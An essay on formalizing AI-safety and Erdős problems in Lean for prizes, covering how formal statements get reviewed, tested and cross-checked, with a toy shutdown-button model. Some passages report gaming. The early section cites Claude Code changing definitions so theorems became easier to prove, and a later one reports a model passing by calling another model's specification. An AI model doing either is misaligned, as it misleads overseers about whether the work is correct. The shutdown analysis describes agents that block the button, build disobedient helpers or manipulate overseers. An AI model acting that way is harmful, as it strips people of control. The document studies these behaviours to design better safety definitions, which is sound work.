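Alignment statements often combine assumptions about the agent, its environment and the people overseeing it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) names three errors that arise when someone translates several sentences together: inventing an assumption, leaving one out, and writing assumptions that contradict each other. AI formalizers may also introduce errors that make a proof easier. In *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a research funding proposal on Manifund, the author reports that the coding assistant Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier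 to prove. This is one person's observation, but a changed definition is easy to miss when the proof that follows it compiles.

There is no known published error rate for formalized alignment properties. The nearest figures come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. These are old models on planning tasks, so the percentages are poor predictors of the error rate for a theorem about shutdown written with a 2026 system. The gap between valid grammar and correct meaning is more relevant, because an organiser may take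 the fact that a file compiles as a sign that it has the right meaning.

Work on actual safety rules has measured other things, such as how often formal rules block an agent. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used AI to turn a policy of 88 rules for medical-record agents into formal rules that can block an agent's actions. They replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks in three set-ups, and the formal rules blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 of the runs that tried to write to a record. They attribute these high rates to covering more of the policy than an earlier hand-written version, which implemented only 23 rules. The agents may well have broken the rules, one of which requires confirmation before any write. But formal rules that were stricter than the English policy would also block nearly everything, so the block rates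 alone don't show whether the blocks were correct.

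## Review by the researchers who posed the problem

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker marked 212 answers as potentially correct, and a team of mathematicians graded them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that 12 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant.

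The remaining 50 were sound arguments about some other question, often a trivial one. Misreadings tend to be easier than the real problem, so they are over-represented among the questions an AI system can answer, and a carefully prepared prize would not necessarily have four out of five solutions answer the wrong question. Most of the 50 arose because Aletheia wasn't given the definitions Bloom's website uses, so it often used another accepted meaning of a technical term, such as strong instead of weak completeness. A list of definitions would have prevented that. Other cases came from copying errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's papers, which a faithful Lean translation would have preserved.

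Lean would have helped with a different part of the grading. In a discussion among Lean users opened by Asher (2026), *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, Joseph Myers said that formalization can separate the 137 wrong answers from the 63 correct ones, but is less useful for deciding whether a correct answer is interesting. Kevin Barreto, who co-wrote the study, replied that he had pushed for translating the answers into Lean. His colleagues decided against it because of the effort needed to verify that the statements were right.

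*Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise argues that only the user can say whether a software specification is correct. For a prize, that judgment belongs to the researchers who posed the problem. They can say which reading they meant, which cases everyone was supposed to ignore, and whether they would welcome a given solution.

### Five problems that needed their author

The original wording of Erdős problem 978 did not exclude cases that a specialist would ignore. It asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is "(k−2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). For k = 5, this means that no prime cubed divides f(n). The polynomial f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8 never meets this condition, because the product of five consecutive integers is always divisible by 8, so 2³ divides every value of f. That answers the literal question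 for this polynomial, but no number theorist would count it as progress.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, finding a better wording took several attempts at formalization. The new version requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. It also requires that, for every prime p, at least one value f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2), which rules out the polynomial above. The library's maintainers send such corrections to Bloom's website so that the informal problem improves too. An organiser should likewise publish the corrected prose with the prize.

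Problem 728 had a fault in the source itself. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where a and b are both greater than εn and a + b is greater than n + C log n. If ε is below 1, a = b = n works for every large enough n, because both products equal n!·n! and a + b = 2n, which is greater than n + C log n. The corrected Lean statement considers only small values of ε and adds the upper limit a + b < n + C′ log n, which rules out a = b = n for large n.

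Barreto announced an AI-generated Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 on January 4, 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording was vague at the time, and his proof settled one version, but no one was sure it was the intended one. The write-up now describes the problem as fully resolved. A sponsor with a prize on the earlier wording would have had to decide whether to pay without being able to ask Erdős.

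The difficulty in problem 741 is the word "density". Let A be a set of whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, is there always a way to split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

The density of a set is the value that the share of numbers from 1 to N belonging to it approaches as N grows. For some sets, the share doesn't approach any single value. The share of numbers with an odd number of digits, for example, keeps swinging between about 9 and 91 percent. This set has a lower density of 1/11 and an upper density of 10/11, but no exact density. It therefore has "positive density" if the term means upper or lower density, but not if it means exact density.

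The choice of reading changes the answer. DeepMind's proof-search agent disproved the exact reading and proved the upper one, while Adamczewski and Bloom list the lower reading as open. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, a documentation page for the Formal Conjectures library, has a Lean statement for each reading. An earlier copy of that page marked the lower reading as true, so the people tracking the problem have disagreed about its status. An organiser who copied Erdős's sentence into Lean would have chosen a reading without noticing.

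Problem 124 shows why a poser should also say what kind of solution would be welcome. Erdős's published wording lacked a hypothesis, so Aristotle's proof solved an easier version of the problem. Feng and colleagues remark that this flaw was fairly obvious because the solution followed so easily from known results. They had more trouble with problem 75, which asks for a graph that needs uncountably many colours even though every finite piece of it contains a large set of points with no links between them. One of their AI models found a substantial proof of a stronger version, though it needed some repair. Outside experts then told them that the website's wording was not what Erdős intended. In the stronger version, the graph should also have had at most ℵ₁ points (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity), but the AI's graph had more.

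The website had accurately copied problem 75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem, although he stated it correctly in two other papers. Living researchers can also misstate their own problems, so an organiser should ask them for every place they have stated the question and compare the versions. The difficulty of a proof is also poor evidence that the problem was stated correctly.

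### How well people judge a formal statement by reading it

The simplest review would be to send the Lean file to the researchers who posed the problem and ask whether it is correct. Experiments with other formal languages suggest that this would miss many errors.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults on rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Each participant saw 30 positions from a simplified game of capture the flag, together with a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. Participants practised first and earned extra money for correct answers.

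On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent. Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were right about valid rules most of the time, but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. The second kind of mistake is the dangerous one for a prize, because a problem statement that allows an unintended solution is like a set of rules that allows a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Researchers who pose a problem might likewise approve the statement once they see that the intended solution satisfies it.

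People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred the rules translated into English, but the translation did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Earlier studies that Siu and colleagues review had more encouraging results, at least for trained readers. Students on a specification course interpreted the symbols of Z, another formal language, correctly 89 percent of the time, though this fell to 63 percent for incomplete operations. But Rick Vinter found in experiments that trained computer scientists sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned things from the real world. This is a particular worry for alignment, where readers may assume that a definition named "overseer" or "shutdown" has the word's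 ordinary meaning.

Programmers have similar trouble with code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged whether logical conditions accurately described what a function does, sometimes with an explanatory comment of varying quality. Automatic checks can catch some of what people miss. In one evaluation described in *Intent Formalization*, they found five specifications with copy-and-paste errors that human labelling had missed.

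None of these experiments involved posers reading Lean statements of their own problems. A poser knows the subject far better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar game, and can spend weeks on one statement, so the accuracy figures don't predict how often a poser would err. The tendency to approve seems more likely to apply to posers, because experienced people showed it too, and posers have an additional reason to see what they expect.

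### A procedure for the review

The steps below are meant to get more than a yes or no from the researchers who posed the problem. No one appears to have tested them as a sequence, but most address a failure described above.

1. The posers write a statement of intent before anyone formalizes the problem. It gives the question in their own words, the cases they consider silly, and examples of results they would be glad or sorry to see the sponsor pay for. Posers who have already seen a draft may just agree with it.

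2. The formalizer lists every definition and every choice, along with the alternatives. Suppose the informal problem asks for an agent that "does not prevent its overseers from shutting it down". The list should cover whether talking the overseers out of it counts as preventing them, whether the overseers can change, and whether an agent that does nothing qualifies. It should also cover the definitions taken from Mathlib.

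3. Someone who reads Lean but has not seen the original problem writes out the formal statement in plain language. The organiser first removes the comments and replaces suggestive names with neutral ones, so that `ShutdownSafe` might become `P1`. The posers then compare this rendering with their statement of intent.

4. The posers give a verdict on several concrete cases, saying whether each should count as a solution. They do this before finding out how the formal statement treats them.

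5. The posers sign one exact version of the file. A commit hash, a code that changes whenever anyone edits the files, identifies which version they approved.

Formalizing even a short sentence can involve many choices. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) uses years of students' attempts to express 15 requirements in a formal language called Alloy. The students produced an average of 137 wrong versions per requirement, each with a different meaning. They wrote 33 for "Only professors can teach courses" and 312 for "A professor cannot teach colleagues." Many of these were probably beginners' mistakes, but the second requirement also leaves open who counts as a colleague. A formalizer has to decide that, and the poser may never have thought about it.

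Some evidence supports translating the formal statement back into English. One study that Siu and colleagues review found that people made many mistakes when turning English into temporal logic but tended to do well in the other direction. In Siu and colleagues' own experiment, however, putting the rules into English did not help people judge them. The task in step 3 is easier, because the posers only have to notice where two pieces of prose differ, not work out every consequence of a rule. The choice of translator also matters, because an expert or a language model may recognise a famous problem and fill in a condition that the Lean text lacks.

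Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, because this may counter the habit of approving whatever they see. An organiser could give the researchers renderings of two or three versions of the problem statement, including one with a deliberate error such as a missing condition. If they can't pick out the faulty version, their approval of the real statement is weak evidence that it is correct, and the organiser should improve the renderings or add more cases before trying again. Asking "How could someone satisfy this without solving your problem?" is likely to produce more objections than asking "Is this right?"

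Many alignment researchers don't read Lean. If the researcher who posed the problem is one of them, they can honestly approve the statement of intent, the plain-language rendering and the verdicts, but not the code. Someone who does read Lean should then sign separately to confirm that the rendering matches the Lean file, so that it's clear who checked what.

Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their project was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Verifying the mathematics took less effort. A prize organiser can do part of this checking once, before the announcement, instead of repeating it for every entry.

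### Bloom's review for FrontierMath Erdős

The closest existing model is the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Bloom chose its problems from 652 that were open at the time. He could not ask Erdős what he meant, but he was a good substitute because he runs the website that records the problems, their history and discussion of them.

Some of the problems, including 138, 208 and 812, contained several possible questions. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that he picked the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest. This makes sense for a prize too, because an entrant is less likely to win with a trivial reading. But the hardest reading may be one that nobody can settle, so whoever poses the problem should choose a reading for its content and not just its difficulty.

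Fifty of the 68 conjectures already had Lean statements in the Formal Conjectures library. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. The benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, and one problem did not fit that format. The problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on which axioms mathematicians accept, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

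The library had no statements for the other 18 conjectures, so an AI pipeline wrote them, and Bloom reviewed each one to confirm that it represented the original problem faithfully. This division of labour is useful because software does the drafting and a person who knows the problems makes the decision. The account of the method doesn't include the number of drafts he had to correct, so we can't use it to estimate how well such a review works. He was also the only named reviewer, and he calls his selection of problems "very personal and subjective".

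An alignment prize can improve on this in one respect, because the researchers who posed the problem will usually be alive to review the formal statement. Their task is harder than Bloom's, though, because they may have to approve a new definition of an agent without a website of earlier discussion to consult. Bloom was choosing among readings built from familiar terms, most of which could be expressed using Mathlib or a short definition.

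### Posers who disagree, reconsider or want to enter

Two researchers who posed the same problem may turn out to mean different things by it. Each should then get a separate formal statement, and the sponsor should either choose one openly or offer a prize for each. The organiser should not settle the disagreement with a vote or with wording vague enough for both to accept. The Formal Conjectures library already encourages several formalizations of an ambiguous informal claim.

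Combining the readings into one statement can let someone win the prize without resolving both. If a sponsor had asked for a proof or disproof of problem 741 under the exact and upper readings together, disproving the exact reading, which is false, would have won the prize whatever the answer to the upper reading. If one reading implies the other, a proof of the stronger one should satisfy both posers, but a disproof of it would satisfy only the poser who meant that reading. If the posers can't write down where they differ, the problem isn't ready for a formal prize.

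The researchers may also change their minds when they see a solution. It is useful for this to happen before the announcement, so the organiser should show them some unwelcome solutions in advance, such as a short deduction from a known theorem, a counterexample that works only in an extreme case, or an agent that is safe because it never does anything. For each, the researchers say whether they would be content for the sponsor to pay. If an answer leads to a change in the text, they review and sign the new version, and their old signatures no longer count.

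Once the prize has been announced, a poser's disappointment with a solution should not affect the award. The organiser can use the signed statement of intent to tell a change of mind from a misformalization. If the solution fits what the posers wrote there, the formal statement captured their intent, and they can propose a harder problem for the next prize. If the solution conflicts with what they wrote, the formal statement was wrong, and the organiser should apply the rules for late defects that were published with the prize.

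Finally, a poser may want to win the prize. Posers know the statement before anyone else and may already have a solution. The contributors to First Proof, for example, had solved their problems before the project gave them to AI systems. This was fine because the contributors were not competing. A poser who planned to compete could keep quiet about a loophole or argue for a definition that suited an unpublished proof. Even posers acting in good faith tend to prefer the definitions they have been working with.

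Anyone who approves the statement should therefore be ineligible for the prize, along with their close collaborators. Researchers who posed the problem but would rather compete should say so before drafting starts and disclose any partial solutions. They can still answer written questions about what they meant if the organiser publishes the answers for all entrants, but someone else has to approve the final version. This may be hard to arrange in a small field. Barreto, for instance, announced the proof of problem 728 and also co-wrote the Aletheia study. If every qualified reviewer wants to enter, the organiser may have to pay one of them not to enter.

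## Test cases of intended and unintended solutions

The posers' verdicts on concrete cases can become the first entries in a test set. The organiser then checks whether the formal statement gives the same verdicts. In Lean, each test is a small theorem. For the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, one test would be that x + 1 qualifies and another that x + 2 does not. The first test would have exposed the faulty draft in the Formal Conjectures library at once.

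The organiser should collect the tests before the formal statement is final, and preferably before the formalizer starts. Someone who has read the draft tends to think of examples it handles well. It also helps to hide a few tests from the formalizer, who might otherwise adjust the wording to fit those particular examples.

### Choosing the cases

The most useful examples that must fail are near misses, which break one condition and meet all the others. The odd covering problem requires distinct odd moduli greater than 1, and four near misses are enough to start with:

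- 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12 include even moduli.
- 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3 and 2 mod 3 repeat a modulus.
- 0 mod 1 uses the modulus 1.
- 0 mod 3 on its own leaves most integers uncovered.

The second and third examples would expose the two faulty drafts described earlier.

Examples that must pass are harder to find, because nobody has found an odd covering system. Any prize for constructing something new has this difficulty. The organiser can instead test parts of the statement separately. The first example above must fail the full statement but pass the definition of a covering system with distinct moduli.

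Solved special cases can also serve as tests. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4k, and *Formal Conjectures* gives k = 167 as the first open case. The 4 × 4 case is known to be true, so a draft that makes it false is wrong.

Boundary values are the smallest or most extreme inputs, such as 0, 1, the empty set, or a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Trying N = 1 would have shown that the draft of Green's question was false.

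The test set also needs a witness, a single example that satisfies all the assumptions. Without one, the assumptions may contradict each other, as they did in the CombiBench statement about the smallest period of a pattern.

Finally, the organiser removes the conditions one at a time and checks whether any verdict changes. If removing a condition changes no verdict, the condition may be redundant, or the test set may lack an example that depends on it. Small changes to the conditions are also worth trying. In the covering problem, changing "greater than 1" to "greater than 2" changes no verdict, because the smallest odd number greater than 1 is 3 and both conditions therefore allow the same odd numbers.

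Contributors to the Formal Conjectures library are asked to test every new definition. The library has 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements, which give basic facts about definitions that other people may reuse. Together they make up 36.4 percent of the library, and about 98 percent of each kind have a Lean proof. Lean can settle many of the tests automatically with `decide`, a command that works through finite calculations.

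These tests are unevenly spread across problem sources. Problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences have 1,455 supporting statements (tests, API statements and textbook facts) for 345 research statements, while the Erdős problems have only 654 for 2,770. The encyclopedia lists the first terms of each sequence, which are probably easy to turn into tests. A definition of a safe agent has no such list, so the organiser of an alignment prize would have to invent most of the test cases.

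No one has published a count of the errors the library's tests prevented. The audit described earlier still found errors in the library, so the tests did not remove the need for other checks.

### An agent with an off button

The example in this part is an illustration, far too simple for a prize. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shutdown problem using a model that the example reduces to a few numbers. The problem was later the subject of one of the AI Alignment Awards contests.

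An agent first decides whether to leave its off button alone or block it. If the agent leaves it alone, someone presses it with probability 1/2. If the agent blocks it, nobody can press it. The agent then works, which earns 10 points, or shuts down, which earns 0. Blocking the button loses 1 point.

A real prize might ask for a rule for setting an agent's rewards that leads to good behaviour in every situation of this kind. The formal statement would then need a definition of good behaviour. Suppose the formalizer drafts it in three stages, adding a condition each time:

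1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent does not change the chance of a press.
3. If nobody presses the button, the agent earns at least 9 of the possible 10.

The posers have already agreed that only the first of these four agents behaves well:

| Agent | Expected earnings | Passes condition 1? | Passes 1 and 2? | Passes all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant: leaves the button alone, shuts down after a press, otherwise works | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
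| Defiant: leaves the button alone and always works | 10 | No | No | No |
| Blocker: blocks the button and works | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Idler: leaves the button alone and always shuts down | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

The blocker satisfies condition 1 vacuously, because nobody ever presses its button. It also earns 9, while the compliant agent earns 5, so an agent trained to earn as much as possible would block rather than comply. Condition 2 rules out the blocker, and condition 3 rules out the idler, a safe but useless agent that satisfies the first two conditions.

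This model is small enough to check completely. The agent has two options for the button and decides separately what to do if it is pressed and if it isn't, which makes eight plans. Six satisfy condition 1, two satisfy conditions 1 and 2, and only the compliant plan satisfies all three. Since one plan satisfies all three, the conditions don't contradict each other.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows that each is needed. The defiant agent passes without condition 1, the blocker passes without condition 2, and the idler passes without condition 3. But this result depends on the numbers chosen. If condition 3 required 9.5 instead of 9, the blocker would fail it, and condition 2 would appear redundant. An organiser who then deleted condition 2 would admit any agent that found a way to block the button while giving up only 0.1. The tests should therefore include a blocker that gives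 up very little.

The chance of a press has two boundary values, 0 and 1. If it is 0, condition 1 is vacuous and the defiant agent passes all three conditions. If it is 1, the event in condition 3 never occurs, and the result depends on how the formalizer wrote the condition. If the condition covers "every case where nobody presses", it is vacuous and the idler passes. If it uses the average earnings over those cases, it divides 0 by 0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so even the compliant agent falls short of 9. The formal statement should either assume a chance strictly between 0 and 1 or specify what happens at both boundary values.

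Carey and Everitt address part of this by asking what the agent would do if a request arrived. They write obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the system has shut down. The "do" means that the request is imposed regardless of what the agent did beforehand. The defiant agent fails this test even if nobody would ever have pressed the button. Their weaker version requires only that a request never actually occurs without a shutdown, and every blocker satisfies that. Condition 2 is still needed alongside the stronger version, because a plan can block the button and still shut down if a request somehow gets through.

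### Unintended solutions outside the model

Suppose the agent can spend 0.5 to build a helper agent that does the same work and ignores the button. The first agent leaves its button alone and shuts down if someone presses it, while the helper keeps working. The pair earns 9.5 whether or not anyone presses the button, which is more than the blocker's 9. All three conditions hold because they mention only the first agent.

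Nobody could have included this case in the tests above, because the model had no way to describe it. The model needs these additions:

- an action that builds a helper;
- a record of whether a helper exists and whether it responds to the button;
- a shutdown event that covers the agent and everything it has built, separate from the agent's own decision to shut down.

Carey and Everitt's model includes the last of these. Their variable S is 0 only when the AI system and any subagents have shut down, and a separate variable represents the agent's decision to obey. An agent can therefore obey and still fail to shut down because it has built a subagent that won't stop. If condition 1 requires S = 0 after a button press, the agent with the disobedient helper fails that condition.

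Soares and colleagues give a serious proposal that would fail for the same reason. They start from the problem of how much to reward an agent for shutting down. In the illustration, suppose the agent receives c for shutting down after a press and nothing for working after one. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + c/2. Blocking the button still earns 9, which is better if c is below 8. If the agent could also press the button itself, with a penalty of 1, it would earn c − 1, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is above 12. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too small a reward encourages an agent to prevent a press and too large a reward encourages it to cause one. A reward of 10, equal to what the agent earns by working when there is no press, avoids both.

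The proposal, utility indifference, maintains that balance for each first action a by adding an adjustment to the shutdown reward:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

U_N is the reward for normal work and U_S is the reward for proper shutdown. After the adjustment, the agent expects the same total reward whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, so it gains nothing by sacrificing normal work to make a press more or less likely.

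The adjustment also cancels any punishment for building a disobedient helper. Suppose an obedient helper leaves the agent with 9.49 if nobody presses, and a disobedient one leaves it with 9.50. The designer sets the shutdown reward at 0 for the obedient helper and −100 for the disobedient one. The adjustments are 9.49 and 109.50, so the totals after a press are again 9.49 and 9.50. The agent builds the disobedient helper to gain an extra 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the punishment.

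Utility indifference is a good test case for a formal statement about shutdown. If it satisfies a draft in a setting where agents can build helpers, the draft is missing a condition. A second test case is an agent that builds an obedient helper, which should pass. A third is an agent that pays an existing AI system to continue its work. A definition of S that covers only what the agent has built would miss that system.

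Another of their examples concerns a coin. The agent earns 10 if the coin comes up heads and 0 if tails. An agent that uses utility indifference values each plan by what it earns when nobody presses the button. It values watching the coin at 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so it values this plan at 10.

A variation satisfies all three conditions of the illustration. People would still press the button with probability 1/2, regardless of the coin, but the agent cuts them off from the button and installs an arm that presses it after tails. The overall chance of a press is still 1/2, so condition 2 holds, but people no longer control the button. To capture this loss of control, the model must include the coin, and condition 2 must require that the chance stays the same after heads and after tails separately.

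Condition 2 can also be too strict. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. The programmers become less likely to press the button, so the agent has changed the chance of a press by behaving well. Most people posing the problem would probably want this agent to pass.

Carey and Everitt's definition allows it. They replace the fixed chance with vigilance, meaning the person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They also require caution, meaning shutdown never leaves people worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this requirement, an agent could make turning it off too harmful. They acknowledge that their definition could still permit other manipulation, such as an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone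 into giving it more computing power. The people posing the problem would have to say whether that agent should win the prize.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), keeps the general form but limits the first two requirements to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request.

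These definitions classify some simple cases differently. An agent fails Thornley's definition but not Thorstad's if it ignores a shutdown request during a harmless task, or if it gets itself switched off because it's about to cause a catastrophe. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility requires subagents to obey shutdown commands, so an agent that builds a disobedient subagent fails it. Thornley says that his notion of shutdownability does not include this requirement.

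The word "try" creates another difficult case. Suppose an agent installs a blocking device that doesn't work. The real chance of a press stays at 1/2, so the agent passes condition 2. In Thornley's model, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that expects the device to work has lowered the relevant chance. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the BLOCK action prevents the shutdown, so an attempt can't fail. A formalizer who borrowed either model would decide the case without asking the posers.

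An organiser should ask the people who posed the problem about cases like these before choosing a definition. Cases on which all the published definitions agree would do little to help choose between them.

Published theorems can also test the assumptions. Thornley's first theorem covers situations where the agent's action affects only the chance of a button press. In these situations, an agent that meets six conditions will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome with one. Suppose a prize asked for an agent that meets all six conditions, prefers to stay on in such a situation and never tries to influence the button. Nobody could win it, and the organiser would notice this when the search for a witness failed.

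An organiser might miss the danger in adding these assumptions because most of them sound harmless. For example, one says that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Adding completeness, which says that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, makes it hard for the agent to avoid a preference about shutdown. Thornley describes a fact-finding agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts among runs of the same length. Under these assumptions, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

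Thorstad disputes how much such theorems show about the danger from real AI systems. He points out that some natural ways to respond to them involve rejecting Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button. This is a reason to test a prize's formal statement with an agent that does care. If the statement includes the assumption, it rules out that agent, which the people posing the problem may not have intended.

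### Automatic checks for vacuity and weakness

Hardware engineers use model checkers, programs that test whether a design meets a formal specification, and have looked for vacuous passes since the 1990s. In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. That figure describes chip designs at one company almost thirty years ago, so it can't predict the rate for Lean statements about agents, but it shows that professional engineers often wrote requirements that passed for the wrong reason.

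The usual check is to alter part of the specification and see whether the result changes. Condition 1 requires the agent to shut down after a press. If "shuts down" is changed to "plays chess", the blocker still passes, so its original pass didn't depend on the shutdown requirement. The compliant agent fails the altered condition, so its original pass is genuine.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, explains that vacuity checking normally requires a specification and a design that has already passed it. A prize has no designs to check before the first entries arrive, so the test cases must stand in for them. For each test case that passes, the organiser can alter each condition of the problem statement in turn and examine the cases that still pass.

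Some vacuous passes will be harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity results highly but regard others as meaningless, which is less clear-cut than IBM's experience. For example, if the posers have agreed that an agent whose button nobody wants to press should pass, then its vacuous pass of condition 1 is not a defect.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls AI agents, describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. It finds no equivalent for the commands and test suites that control most AI agents. A prize's test suite could have the same weakness, with many tests that would pass whatever plausible mistake the formal statement contained. The organiser can check by deliberately introducing errors into the statement, such as a missing condition or a reversed inequality.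 If an altered statement passes every test and isn't equivalent to the original, the test suite needs another case.

Software researchers use a similar method, mutation testing, to find specifications that are too weak. They make small changes to a program that meets its specification and check whether the changed program still meets it. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) describes a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to programs in the verification language Dafny. The evaluation covered 794 real programs. Manual analysis of some of the changed programs that still met their specifications found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. This step needed a person because a changed program may behave exactly like the original or differ in a way that doesn't matter.

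*DafnyCert* (2026) requires stronger evidence before it certifies a specification as weak: a second program that meets the specification, and an allowed input on which its output differs from the original program's. The search can take a lot of computation, because there may be hundreds of ways to change a single method, and the method's restrictions may leave few inputs to try. *DafnyCert* also notes that MutDafny's changes were not designed to expose weak specifications, and adds new ones for that purpose.

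A prize poser can do something equivalent by starting with an agent that should pass and changing one thing about it. Changing the compliant agent's response to a press produces the defiant agent, and changing its behaviour without a press produces the idler. This can't be fully automatic. Dafny researchers have an original program to compare against, but two good shutdown methods may lead to different actions in the same situation, and the poser has to decide whether the difference matters. Mutation also produces only agents that can be described in the model, so it could not have produced the helper in the first version of the illustration.

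### Why a perfect score is not enough

Two different statements can agree on every test. Under all three readings of "density" in problem 741, the even numbers and the odd numbers each have density 1/2, and the multiples of 3 have density 1/3. A formalizer could add hundreds of such tests without distinguishing the readings. That requires a set with no exact density, such as the numbers with an odd number of digits, and people are unlikely to include one unless they already suspect that the word is ambiguous.

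The people who designed the model also write the test cases, and they may overlook the same things in both. ARC named the human simulator as a must-fail case before its contest opened, but modified versions of it still defeated entrants' proposals. A solution to an open problem will probably contain an idea that nobody has written down, so the organiser can't have tested the statement on it. Tests are best at catching mistakes that someone can imagine, such as a missing condition or a bad value at zero.

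The test cases remain useful after the first pass because a correction to the statement can introduce a new error. For instance, when the formalizer extends condition 1 to cover subagents, a badly written definition might treat an agent with no subagents as unable to shut down, and the compliant agent would then fail. The organiser should therefore rerun all the test cases after every change and add a new one whenever a later check finds an error they missed.

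## Comparing independent formalizations

A second formalizer can expose a mistake that nobody thought to test for. Suppose two people turn the same prose into Lean without talking to each other. One takes "subagent" to mean a program the agent wrote, while the other includes any system working on the agent's behalf. Even if neither suspects that the word is ambiguous, the organiser will find out when comparing the two files.

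*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a software project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that began with two independent specifications in a formal language. The engineers compared the specifications mathematically and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the software.

### How to run the comparison

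Every formalizer works from the same informal text, which should be the posers' statement of intent. They may read the literature and use Mathlib, but they don't see each other's drafts or discuss the problem. An organiser can take questions by email and send the answer to everyone if a question reveals a general flaw in the text, as Knight and Leveson did with their programmers.

Even a little shared information can make the comparison worthless. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one AI model turn the entry rules of clinical trials into a Dafny specification and another write a program that Dafny checked against it. The program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents when both models received the same list of facts, but two copies of one model agreed only 59.3 percent of the time when each read the text separately. In another pairing, a weaker model once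 passed by calling the other model's specification instead of working out its own answer.

Each formalizer also keeps a log of choices, like the list made for the posers' review, and finishes it before seeing the other draft. Two Lean files can look very different and mean the same thing, so the logs show where to look first. For the requirement that an agent "does not prevent its overseers from shutting it down", two logs might include these entries:

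| Choice | Formalizer A | Formalizer B |
|---|---|---|
| What has to shut down | The agent | The agent and everything it has built |
| What counts as preventing | Any reduction in the chance of a press | Making a press impossible |
| Who the overseers are | A fixed list of people | A fixed list of people |

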